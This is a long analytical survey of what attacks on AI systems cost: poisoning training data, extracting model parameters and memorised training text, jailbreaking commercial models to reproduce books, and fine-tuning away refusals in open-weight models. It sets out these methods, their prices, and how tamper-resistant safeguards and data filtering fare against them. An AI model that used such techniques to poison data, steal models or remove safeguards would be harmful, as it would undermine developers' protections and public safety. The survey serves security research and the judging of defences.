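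Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at comments on ordinary web pages. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of Dolma 3, and found comments on 3.4% of them. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into saved copies, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed Dolma 3's filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is the product of the three:

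> 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wants a given number of documents in the dataset has to divide by that chance, as in the table below.

| Route | Chance that one attempt gets in | Attempts for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Timed Wikipedia edits (English, 2022) | 6.5% | about 3,800 |
| Comments on random web pages (2026) | 0.13% | about 190,000 |
| Online advertisements (2026) | practically none | not feasible |

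The advertisements fail because their content does not appear in the page text that crawlers save. Only about 6,500 of the 190,000 pages would have comments, and software can skip the rest. Graf and colleagues consider that volume feasible with automated posting.

But 250 comments contain much less text than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments, since the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Gibberish is also a poor choice of text to post, because it lost its effect when Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the data, as some developers now do. About two-thirds of the planted claims about products survived the rewriting.

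Even the claims had little lasting effect. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens shifted preferences towards the promoted brand by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues may also have overestimated the attacker's access, because they posted nothing on real sites and could not see all of the sites' spam protections. An attacker who runs their own websites, as propaganda networks do, would not need comment sections but would still have to get past the filters.

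Anthropic's point about access is fairly convincing for text from the open web, but less so for any source where an attacker can know in advance what developers will copy and when.

### What happened to the price

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem and recommended cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It changes if the file changes, so users can discard any image that no longer matches the original. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with hashes of their images. The team also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

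Buying expired domains achieves nothing against a user who checks the hashes, whatever the attacker spends. But the checks throw away many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes, since websites often resize or re-encode pictures. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional, and the checking in img2dataset is optional too. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, but an attacker can fool them.

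The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked such checks, and that three more had been released without hashes since their first draft. Both points seem right. The $60 was the price of exploiting missing checks, so it can change as soon as people add them.

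Some newer datasets, such as *DataComp* (2023), publish a hash with each image address to guard against poisoning. But *DataComp*'s pool of 12.8 billion images still exists only as a list, so users have to download the images from the live web, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) hosts its images directly, which it can do because they are out of copyright, so attackers cannot replace them by taking over the original web addresses.

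LAION-5B, the successor to LAION-400M, went offline for a different reason. LAION (2024), the non-profit that maintains both, withdrew it in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024, and users must now state their affiliation to get it. LAION had computed hashes of the original images in March 2023 because of the poisoning study, and it used them to find the illegal material. The hashes can also be used to detect images replaced after March 2023, but not images that an attacker replaced between the original collection and that date, because those hashes would match the poisoned images.

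The conditions behind the Wikipedia estimate have also changed. Wikimedia, the foundation behind the encyclopedia, now provides the snapshots monthly and directs users to a newer export system. They used to come out twice a month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. The 6.5% estimate depended on how the old system worked and may not apply to the new one.

No one appears to have repeated the survey of domain prices. The lists appear to be decaying, which could make the attack cheaper. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a download of DataComp that tried 372 million addresses and got an image from 76.1% of them. But a missing image does not mean that the domain is for sale, so this figure can't be used to calculate a new price. The paper does show that people were still collecting images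 from such lists in 2026.

The $60 estimate therefore still holds reasonably well when somebody downloads images from an old list of addresses without checking them. COYO-700M is the most likely case, though the true price today could be lower or higher. The estimate does not apply to downloads with verified hashes, and it never applied to the text that developers use to train chatbots.

In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, covered split-view poisoning in *AI Data Security*, guidance issued with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. CPO Magazine, reporting on the guidance, said a domain can cost as little as tens of dollars and listed the technique among those that "malicious actors have been seen using". Carlini and colleagues had searched two datasets for such an attack and found none.

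## Query counts and paid tests for extracting models and training data

Access, the expensive part of poisoning, is cheap for extraction because any customer can query a commercial model through its API (the interface that lets other software use the model) and study the answers. How much an attacker can learn this way depends on the target. In published tests, researchers obtained passages of ChatGPT's training text for about two cents each and the last layer of a small OpenAI model for $4. Nobody has published a price for extracting all the parameters of a leading language model, and the query counts for small models can't be used to calculate one.

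### Exact copies of small models

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models hosted on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. They had trained these models in their own accounts as stand-ins for other customers' models.

Their simplest target was logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* that an input belongs to a class, such as borrowers who will repay a loan. With *d* input features *x*, the model follows this formula:

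> log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*x*<sub>d</sub> + *β*

The attacker chooses the features and the service returns *p*, so each query yields one linear equation in the *d* + 1 unknown parameters. Solving for them takes *d* + 1 queries, and no method can do it with fewer. Upper and lower bounds rarely match like this. Extracting the test models of this kind took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than 10 cents on Google's service.

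Neural networks have no such direct solution, but small ones were still cheap to copy. Copying one with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. When a service returned only the predicted class, without probabilities, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, copying the small network would then cost up to $560 instead of about $6.

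Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered a network's parameters almost exactly, rather than just making a close copy. Their attack applies to networks made of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The output of such a network changes along straight lines, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. Attackers can work out that neuron's weights by measuring the size of the kink in different input directions. Once they have recovered one layer, they can remove its effect and move on to the next.

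One attack copied a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained to read handwritten digits, in less than an hour using about 3 million queries. Query counts were falling quickly at the time. On a network with 210 parameters, a rival attack had used about 4.2 million queries, while this one used about 66,000. The rival's figure therefore overstated the number of queries needed to copy that network by a factor of 64.

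Computing time was a harder limit. In most layers, the attack could recover a neuron's weights but not their overall sign, so it had to try every combination of signs. A layer with *n* neurons has 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, which is manageable for a couple of dozen neurons but infeasible for 256. Three years later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to try every combination. Its method found the signs of all 2,048 hidden neurons in a network with 1.2 million parameters in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. That time excludes the rest of the extraction, but the result still shows that 2<sup>256</sup> combinations was not a lower bound on the work required.

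### Why the counts do not carry over to language models

Extracting the digit-reading network took about 30 queries per parameter. At that rate, extracting the largest version of Meta's original LLaMA, which has 65 billion parameters, would take about 1.9 trillion queries. But the attack does not work on such a model, so this figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the queries needed.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists five obstacles to using older extraction attacks on language models. Language models take in tokens instead of continuous numbers, so an attacker cannot change an input slightly to look for a kink in the output. They often use smoother neurons than ReLUs. They contain components that the older attacks could not handle, such as attention, which combines information from different parts of a text. They are orders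 of magnitude larger, and their APIs return numbers with limited precision.

The attacks on small networks also relied on conditions that favored the attacker. In 2020, the attacker had to know the network's architecture, input any numbers they chose and see the complete output, and the network had to compute with 64-bit precision. Later attacks relaxed some of these conditions but usually had other limits. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), the attacker sees only the predicted class, but the tests on each layer assume that the attacker already knows the earlier layers exactly. The target network classified small photographs with 52% accuracy, while the best image models at the time reached 99.5%.

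*Navigating the Deep* (2025) moved on to networks that had eight hidden layers but were very narrow. In one test with 16 neurons per layer, extracting the first layer alone took almost three hours and about 5.4 million queries. Some later layers were still incomplete after 36 hours.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (November 2026) reports the result closest to a real language model, the extraction of a complete transformer block. Language models stack many of these blocks. The extracted block included attention and, in one version, neurons without kinks, and the tests covered targets that compute with 16-bit precision. That deals with two of the five obstacles from 2024 and part of a third. But the attacker chose the block's inputs and saw its outputs. A chatbot's customers can't do this for a block in the middle of the stack, because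 they can only enter text into the whole model and read the text it produces.

Theory does not rule out an efficient attack. According to *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025), Liu and Moitra showed that, under a theoretical model, an attacker can use queries to steal any language model of low rank, which roughly means that its outputs depend on relatively few underlying quantities. This result shows what is possible in principle and does not estimate the cost of stealing a commercial model.

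The belief that extracting a frontier model's parameters through queries would be prohibitively expensive has held up so far. It still warrants caution in planning, because it rests on the lack of a known method, as the apparent difficulty of the sign problem did until 2023. An attacker who only wants the model's abilities would probably use distillation instead, training another model on its outputs.

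### One layer for less than $20

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues avoided most of these obstacles by starting from the output and settling for one layer. At its last step, a language model turns its hidden state, a list of *h* numbers, into a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix *W* with *l* rows and *h* columns:

> scores = *W* × hidden state

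The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. The smallest LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so the scores it gives those tokens can vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

Suppose a model had a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Every set of scores would then be *a* times the first column of *W* plus *b* times the second. Once an attacker had two sufficiently different sets, every later set would be a mixture of those two, so the attacker would know the hidden state is two numbers wide. The same method works at full size. When the team queried the open model Pythia-1.4B, new answers stopped adding information after about 2,048, the model's true width.

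An attacker can also recover *W* from the scores, but only up to an unknown *h* × *h* matrix, because many pairs of *W* and hidden state produce the same scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains a refinement that narrows this uncertainty to a rotation or reflection, though the 2024 team had no efficient algorithm for it.

No commercial API returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The team could combine these two features to work out four scores per query. Extracting the whole layer takes about one score per parameter.

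| OpenAI model | Cost of measuring the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, instruct version | $200 | $2,000 (projected) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, chat version | $800 | $8,000 (projected) |

OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed the widths. The only projection for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the paper's summary, $2,000, is for the instruct version, which is not conversational. The chat version adds about seven tokens of overhead to every query, which probably explains much of the difference in price.

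The attack recovers the last layer, which is a small part of the model. In LLaMA, that layer holds about 1.9% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.4% in the 65-billion one. The width gives a clue to the model's total size, which companies often keep secret. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the next one.

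Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the other team had withheld at OpenAI's request, at about 4,096 and put the cost of their queries at under $1,000. That is close to the $200 and $800 in the table, so the cost estimate for measuring the width held up. The team chose not to run the full-layer attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, to protect its parameters, so the cost projections for that attack are untested.

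After the team warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack is about ten times cheaper when a customer can both adjust scores and see probabilities, so banning the combination would raise the projected cost from $2,000 to about $20,000, which a competitor could still easily afford.

If the API never shows probabilities, the best method needs 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25, about 15 times as many. The team calculated that any method would need at least half as many queries as this one, which gives defenders a lower bound, though only for that interface.

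Removing the score adjustment altogether would stop every version of the attack that the team tested, but some customers use it to control what a model writes. The team also warned that other settings might leak the same information. The $4 and $12 prices were accurate for the API of January 2024, but they are little help in estimating what the attack would cost today. OpenAI has since retired both models.

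### Memorised text in GPT-2 and ChatGPT

The main difficulty in extracting training text from a language model is distinguishing memorised passages from newly generated text. In 2021, a team that included Carlini extracted 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed them by searching Google by hand. The team acknowledged that the true amount was probably much larger.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack with automatic checking. They prompted GPT-2 and other models with short snippets of web text until each had generated a billion tokens, then searched nine terabytes of text from public training datasets for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. GPT-2 produced 165,628 different matching sequences, 276 times the earlier count. Part of the gap arises because one long passage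 contains many 50-token sequences. But Nasr and colleagues concluded that the old attack had been working far better than anyone could verify, so the 2021 figure made extraction look much more expensive than it was.

With similar prompts, 0.02% of ChatGPT's output matched the collection, compared with 0.85% for the instruct version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team then found an attack that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce training text 150 times as often. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, at about two cents each. A cost estimate based on the original prompts would have been about 150 times too high.

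Training the model as a chatbot had apparently hidden the memorised text without removing it. The team took passages it had already extracted from the chat version and gave the chat and instruct versions all but the last 50 tokens of each passage. The chat version completed 3.5% of the passages correctly, and the instruct version completed 75%.

The $200 does not include the cost of checking whether the model's outputs match text on the web. Building the searchable collection and running all the paper's lookups took three weeks on a machine with 176 cores. An attacker who can tolerate mistakes could instead use a cheap statistical filter. More than 30% of the outputs it selected were on the web.

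The automatic check missed any passage that was not in the collection it searched. In a sample of 494 outputs, a manual web search found 150 copied passages, while the automatic check found 70. If that ratio holds for the other outputs, each passage cost closer to one cent.

These prices are for whatever text the model happens to produce. Of the outputs the team examined for personal information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised, including contact details. But someone looking for a particular person's address could spend far more than $200 without finding it.

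Nasr and colleagues also estimated how much more training data a bigger budget would extract. They used a statistical method that takes how often known passages repeat and predicts how often new ones will appear. For ChatGPT, it gave a minimum of 1.5 million memorised sequences. The team had little trust in this figure because the same method had given far too low a minimum for GPT-Neo 6B, an open model. From a billion tokens of that model's output, it had predicted at least 3.6 million sequences, but the team found more than 30 million after generating 500 times as much text. By comparing ChatGPT with GPT-Neo 6B, they guessed that the true total for ChatGPT was hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text.

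That guess is unlikely to be tested directly. The team found the flaw in July 2023, told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing, and OpenAI worked with them to mitigate it. The attack had not worked on any other commercial model they tried. The two-cent price was therefore a sound measurement of one fault in one model, but not a basis for predicting what extraction from a different chatbot would cost.

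### The price of a book

Later researchers tried to extract whole books that they had chosen in advance. They began with open-weight models, where an attacker controls every setting. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books so thoroughly that it could reproduce the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from a short prompt.

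Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the same on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it repeatedly to continue. Two refused at first, so the team used a simple jailbreak that tries random variations of a request until one works. They describe the open-weight extractions as significantly cheaper than their own. The table shows the best results for the first Harry Potter novel, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

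| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Cost | Cost per 1% of the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 | $1.25 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 | $0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | none | 76.8% | $2.44 | $0.03 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | none | 70.3% | $8.16 | $0.12 |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not show which one leaks most easily. It also does not cover books that a model has not memorised. Most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. The team spent $124.49 with Claude on *A Game of Thrones*, and the longest passage it recovered was 1,091 words. It spent $42.36 with Grok and recovered 1.3% of the same book. Claude reproduced four books almost completely, two of them still in copyright in the United States. The team had mostly picked titles that Llama was known to have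 memorised, so the attack may not work on an arbitrary book at any price.

The costs in the table cover only the requests for the model to continue the text. They exclude the jailbreak attempts, which the team calls cheap, and the trial runs it used to find good settings for each model. Verification also required a copy of the book, which an attacker who needed to extract it would not have.

The likely user of this attack is a copyright holder looking for evidence. In two American lawsuits over AI training, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown convincingly that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. $120 is a trivial sum for such evidence, and even the 4% from GPT-4.1, about 3,200 words, might be useful.

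The GPT-4.1 result also understates what the model had memorised. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, but its refusals were inconsistent. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. This took more effort and required the opening sentence of every chapter, so the $1.37 figure is not the cost of extracting the larger amount of text.

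Disclosure had less effect here than on the attack against OpenAI's last layers. Ahmed and colleagues told all four companies about their results on 9 September 2025. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet models in its chat application. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. The companies could not fix the problem by removing one API feature, because the attack uses little more than the ability to ask for more text. Several models had filters against reproducing copyrighted material, but the team got past them by adjusting settings such as the length of each answer.

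## Fine-tuning experiments on removing safeguards from open-weight models

A developer that releases an open-weight model can't withdraw or change the copies people have downloaded. Anthropic could withdraw Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application, and OpenAI could change its API, because both companies kept their models on their own servers. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing requests, and the published cost of doing this to a 70-billion-parameter model fell from under $200 in 2023 to under $2.50 in 2024. Defences designed to resist such training have tended to fail when other researchers attacked them. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data works much better, but in the models tested so far, it raised the attacker's computing cost to only about $50 to $80.

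### What changes when the attacker has a copy

Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it for what. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), developers also can't monitor a downloaded model's inputs or outputs, so classifiers like Anthropic's offer no protection once someone runs the model without them.

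Most components of an attack's cost therefore shrink. The attacker doesn't need accounts or have to replace banned ones. They can test as many variations as they like without anyone noticing, and one that works will keep working. The only new expense is the hardware to run the model, which can be considerable for the largest models.

Flaws also last longer in open-weight models, because the developer cannot block jailbreaks on copies that people have downloaded. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They tested it through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could still block it.

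The first attacker can also share the result. Volkov (2024) notes in *Badllama 3* that the changes that strip a model's refusals fit in a file of under 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of the model. After Meta released Llama 3 70B, it took 20 days for somebody to publish a good version without refusals. From then on, other attackers could simply download one, so the figures below mostly describe what the first attacker pays.

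### The price of removing refusals

The lowest early price was for a hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's paid service for less than $0.20. They then tested it on 330 requests that OpenAI's or Meta's rules prohibited and that were not among the training examples. GPT-4 rated 88.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers at the highest level of harmfulness, compared with 1.8% before fine-tuning.

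The same ten examples had less effect on Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, where the rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. Fifty examples raised it to 80.3%, and a hundred did not raise it further. Fine-tuning on the ten examples took only five steps.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did the same to a model ten times as large. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, which let the team use a single rented graphics processor (GPU). The original model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 0.6%. The altered model scored about the same as the original on two tests of general ability.

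Volkov repeated the exercise on Llama 3 in 2024. A 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese open-weight model, cost under $500, according to two summaries, Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* and the automatically generated *Kimi K2.5*.

| Test | Model | Cost | What the cost covers | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | under $0.20 | Fee for the fine-tuning service | Highest harmfulness score on 88.8% of requests |
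| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | under $200 | GPU rental and making the training data | Refusals down from 95% to 0.6% |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3 8B | under $0.50 | GPU rental | Success rate similar to the best jailbreaks |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3 70B | under $2.50 | GPU rental | Success rate similar to the best jailbreaks |
| Kimi K2.5 evaluation, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | under $500 | Computing, but not about ten hours of work | Refusals down from 100% to 5% |

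The closest comparison is between the two 70-billion-parameter models, for which the cost fell by a factor of 80 in nine months. Part of that drop comes from a difference in accounting. Lermen and colleagues' $200 included the cost of generating training data, and seems to have covered several smaller models as well. Volkov reused their data, about 5,000 questions and answers, and counted only the GPU time. The rest of the drop reflects a real reduction in GPU time, which by Volkov's account fell from tens of hours in 2023 to minutes in 2024 because of better methods. One of the newer methods needs no training, and a free online service was enough to alter the 8-billion-parameter model in half an hour.

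The $200 estimate was therefore too high as a forecast, though it still holds as an upper bound. Volkov expected costs to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025, but none of these later results tests that forecast on a model the size of Llama 3 70B. The Kimi K2.5 figure doesn't contradict it, because that model is far larger.

The success measures are less precise than the prices. Lermen and colleagues mainly counted refusals, by searching for stock phrases and having a person read the answers to one set of requests. Volkov used a classifier to judge whether each answer was an attempt to fulfil the request, and warns that a model could score highly while producing gibberish. The general ability tests make that unlikely here, but they do not show how much an altered model would help someone with a dangerous project. The prices cover only the removal of refusals, not the additional cost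 of getting something useful out of the model.

### Fine-tuning services and accidental removal

A company that sells fine-tuning can defend itself in ways that the publisher of an open-weight model cannot. When Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of safe behaviour to a set of 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 91.8% to 23.0%. OpenAI could require that mixture for every customer, but someone training a downloaded model would leave the safe examples out.

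Screening the customers' data is harder. OpenAI's checks at the time flagged none of the harmful examples. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only trained the model to be obedient. These examples raised the harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%, and none of the screening tools they tried flagged them.

Some customers weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2-7b-Chat's from 0.3% to 16.1%. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) uses this effect as a deliberate attack. An attacker who can use harmless data does not need to collect harmful examples, which removes one of the few remaining expenses.

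Later models had the same weakness as those in the first study. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) reported it in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open-weight DeepSeek model. FAR.AI's later overview, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, gives harmfulness scores close to 100% for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 after training that combined fine-tuning with jailbreaks. Neither publication gives a price to compare with the original $0.20, so they support the finding but can't be used to check the figure.

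### Safeguards trained to resist tampering

If refusals are this cheap to remove, a developer might try to build a model that resists the removal. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) claimed the first strong success. Before the model is released, the method repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack on it and then adjusts the parameters so that the same attack would make less progress.

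An early version blocked the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attacker recovered quickly, so a short test would have overstated its resistance. The team changed what the training rewarded, and the final version resisted the whole attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguard resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They assumed an attacker with a limited budget, and gave 500 steps as an example. They tested the safeguard against up to 26 attacks that varied in their data, length and training settings. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, on which random guessing scores 25%.

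The headline comparison averages results across all the attacks, but an attacker would use whichever one works best. A model that completely withstood 25 attacks but failed against the 26th would have an excellent average and almost no protection against someone who knew about the 26th. The team that built the defence looked for such attacks and added some that had broken earlier versions to the test, but no one outside the team took part in that search.

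Later in 2024, Qi and others re-examined the method and found that modest changes to the attack setup could undo the reported resistance (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) reported that earlier defences resisted a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. If that is right, the claim of hundreds of steps was roughly ten times too high.

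### What "resists 500 steps" means

A claim that a safeguard resists some number of fine-tuning steps is a lower bound that holds only for the data, settings and methods the testers tried, up to the point where they stopped. Someone else may get past the safeguard in fewer steps with a different learning rate, or without fine-tuning at all.

The amount of work in a step also varies between experiments. Each of Qi and colleagues' steps on Llama-2-7b-Chat covered ten short conversations. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps, or about 30,000 tokens per step. In a 2026 experiment on protein models, each step covered up to 262,144 tokens. At that maximum, 305 million tokens would take fewer than 1,200 steps.

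*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) converts the training steps in O'Brien and colleagues' attack into dollars, which makes the claims easier to judge. Four runs of the attack had taken about 17 hours on two GPUs, or a little under 10 GPU-hours per run. At $5 per GPU-hour, a run costs about $50, or half a cent per step. At this rate, 500 steps on a model of that size would cost about $2.50, and a few dozen would cost less than 25 cents.

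Even if the 2024 defence had worked as first reported, it would have added only a few dollars to the attacker's computing bill. Its real purpose was arguably to make the attack fail at any reasonable length of fine-tuning, but nobody had tested it on runs long enough to cost an attacker serious money.

### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its pretraining data. They used keyword lists and a classifier to find and remove text related to biological threats. According to the University of Oxford (2025), this removed about 8–9% of the dataset, and the filtered models did just as well on standard tasks. The team reported that its 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text. UK AISI described filtering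 as more than ten times as effective against such attacks as defences added after training.

The difference probably comes from what the attacker has to do. Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place and teaches it when not to answer. Ten examples can undo that for hundreds of unrelated requests, because the model only has to learn to stop refusing. Much of the dangerous material was left out of a filtered model's training data, so the attacker has to teach it the subject. The work then grows with the amount of missing knowledge, and the attacker needs suitable text, which may be hard to find or assemble.

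Stephen Casper, one of the study's lead authors, said in Oxford's announcement that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment could not establish this, because it tested only one training budget, and a model that can learn biology from text can learn more if it is trained on more text.

Maiwald and colleagues read the same result almost the opposite way. They say that recovering the lost performance takes 10,000 steps, and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The original report presents 10,000 steps as the length of attack that the models resisted. $50 is therefore roughly an upper bound on the cost of a successful attack in Maiwald and colleagues' reading, but a lower bound in the original report's. On either reading, the most demanding attack in the study was cheap to run, at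 least for someone who had the text and knew how to fine-tune a model.

An attacker who has the text can also skip the training and give it to the model along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied this way. However, someone who already has the relevant documents may need the model less.

### The test on protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at UK AISI, ran the most direct test of what it costs to reverse a filter. They used protein language models, which learn by predicting hidden amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) in a sequence. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and the same ability might help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release the models with open weights, and their preferred safeguard is filtering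 out viruses.

The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They could then compare the two versions to measure how much ability the filter had removed. Tests on released models usually lack an unfiltered version for this comparison.

The filter worked, and worked better on larger models. One test compared predicted and measured effects of mutations, using a correlation on which 1 is a perfect ranking. On viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest without the filter and 0.071 higher with it. On other proteins, it scored 0.232 higher without the filter and 0.231 higher with it.

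The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered versions. The table shows the compute and money needed to recover the ability to predict hidden amino acids in the group of viruses that required the most fine-tuning. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations, and the prices assume $4 per GPU-hour.

| Parameters | Computing needed (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
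|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $13–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

Every model recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the roughly 315 billion used in pretraining. Restoring capability on the viruses that matter most for safety cost less than restoring it on the ones in the table. At 650 million parameters, restoring it took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6, for the group of dangerous pathogens and cost less than $2 for other viruses that infect humans.

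The team fine-tuned the largest filtered model using only laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. An unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so the filter still had some effect.

UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable", and notes that developers have sometimes cited it as a reason for releasing a model openly. Earlier evidence from Evo 2, a working model of DNA, also suggested that filtering may not be durable. Its developers had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms from its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues improved some of the missing abilities by fine-tuning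 the model on those genomes. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the loss they recovered.

The $79 figure could be too high or too low. Maiwald and colleagues tried only one kind of attack and think cheaper ones are plausible. They also left out the cost of finding and preparing the data, which is small for viral proteins because most of the sequences are public. That cost could be much larger than the computing bill for a subject where the important material is secret or scattered. Their tests measured skill at predicting proteins, which is several steps away from the ability to make a weapon.

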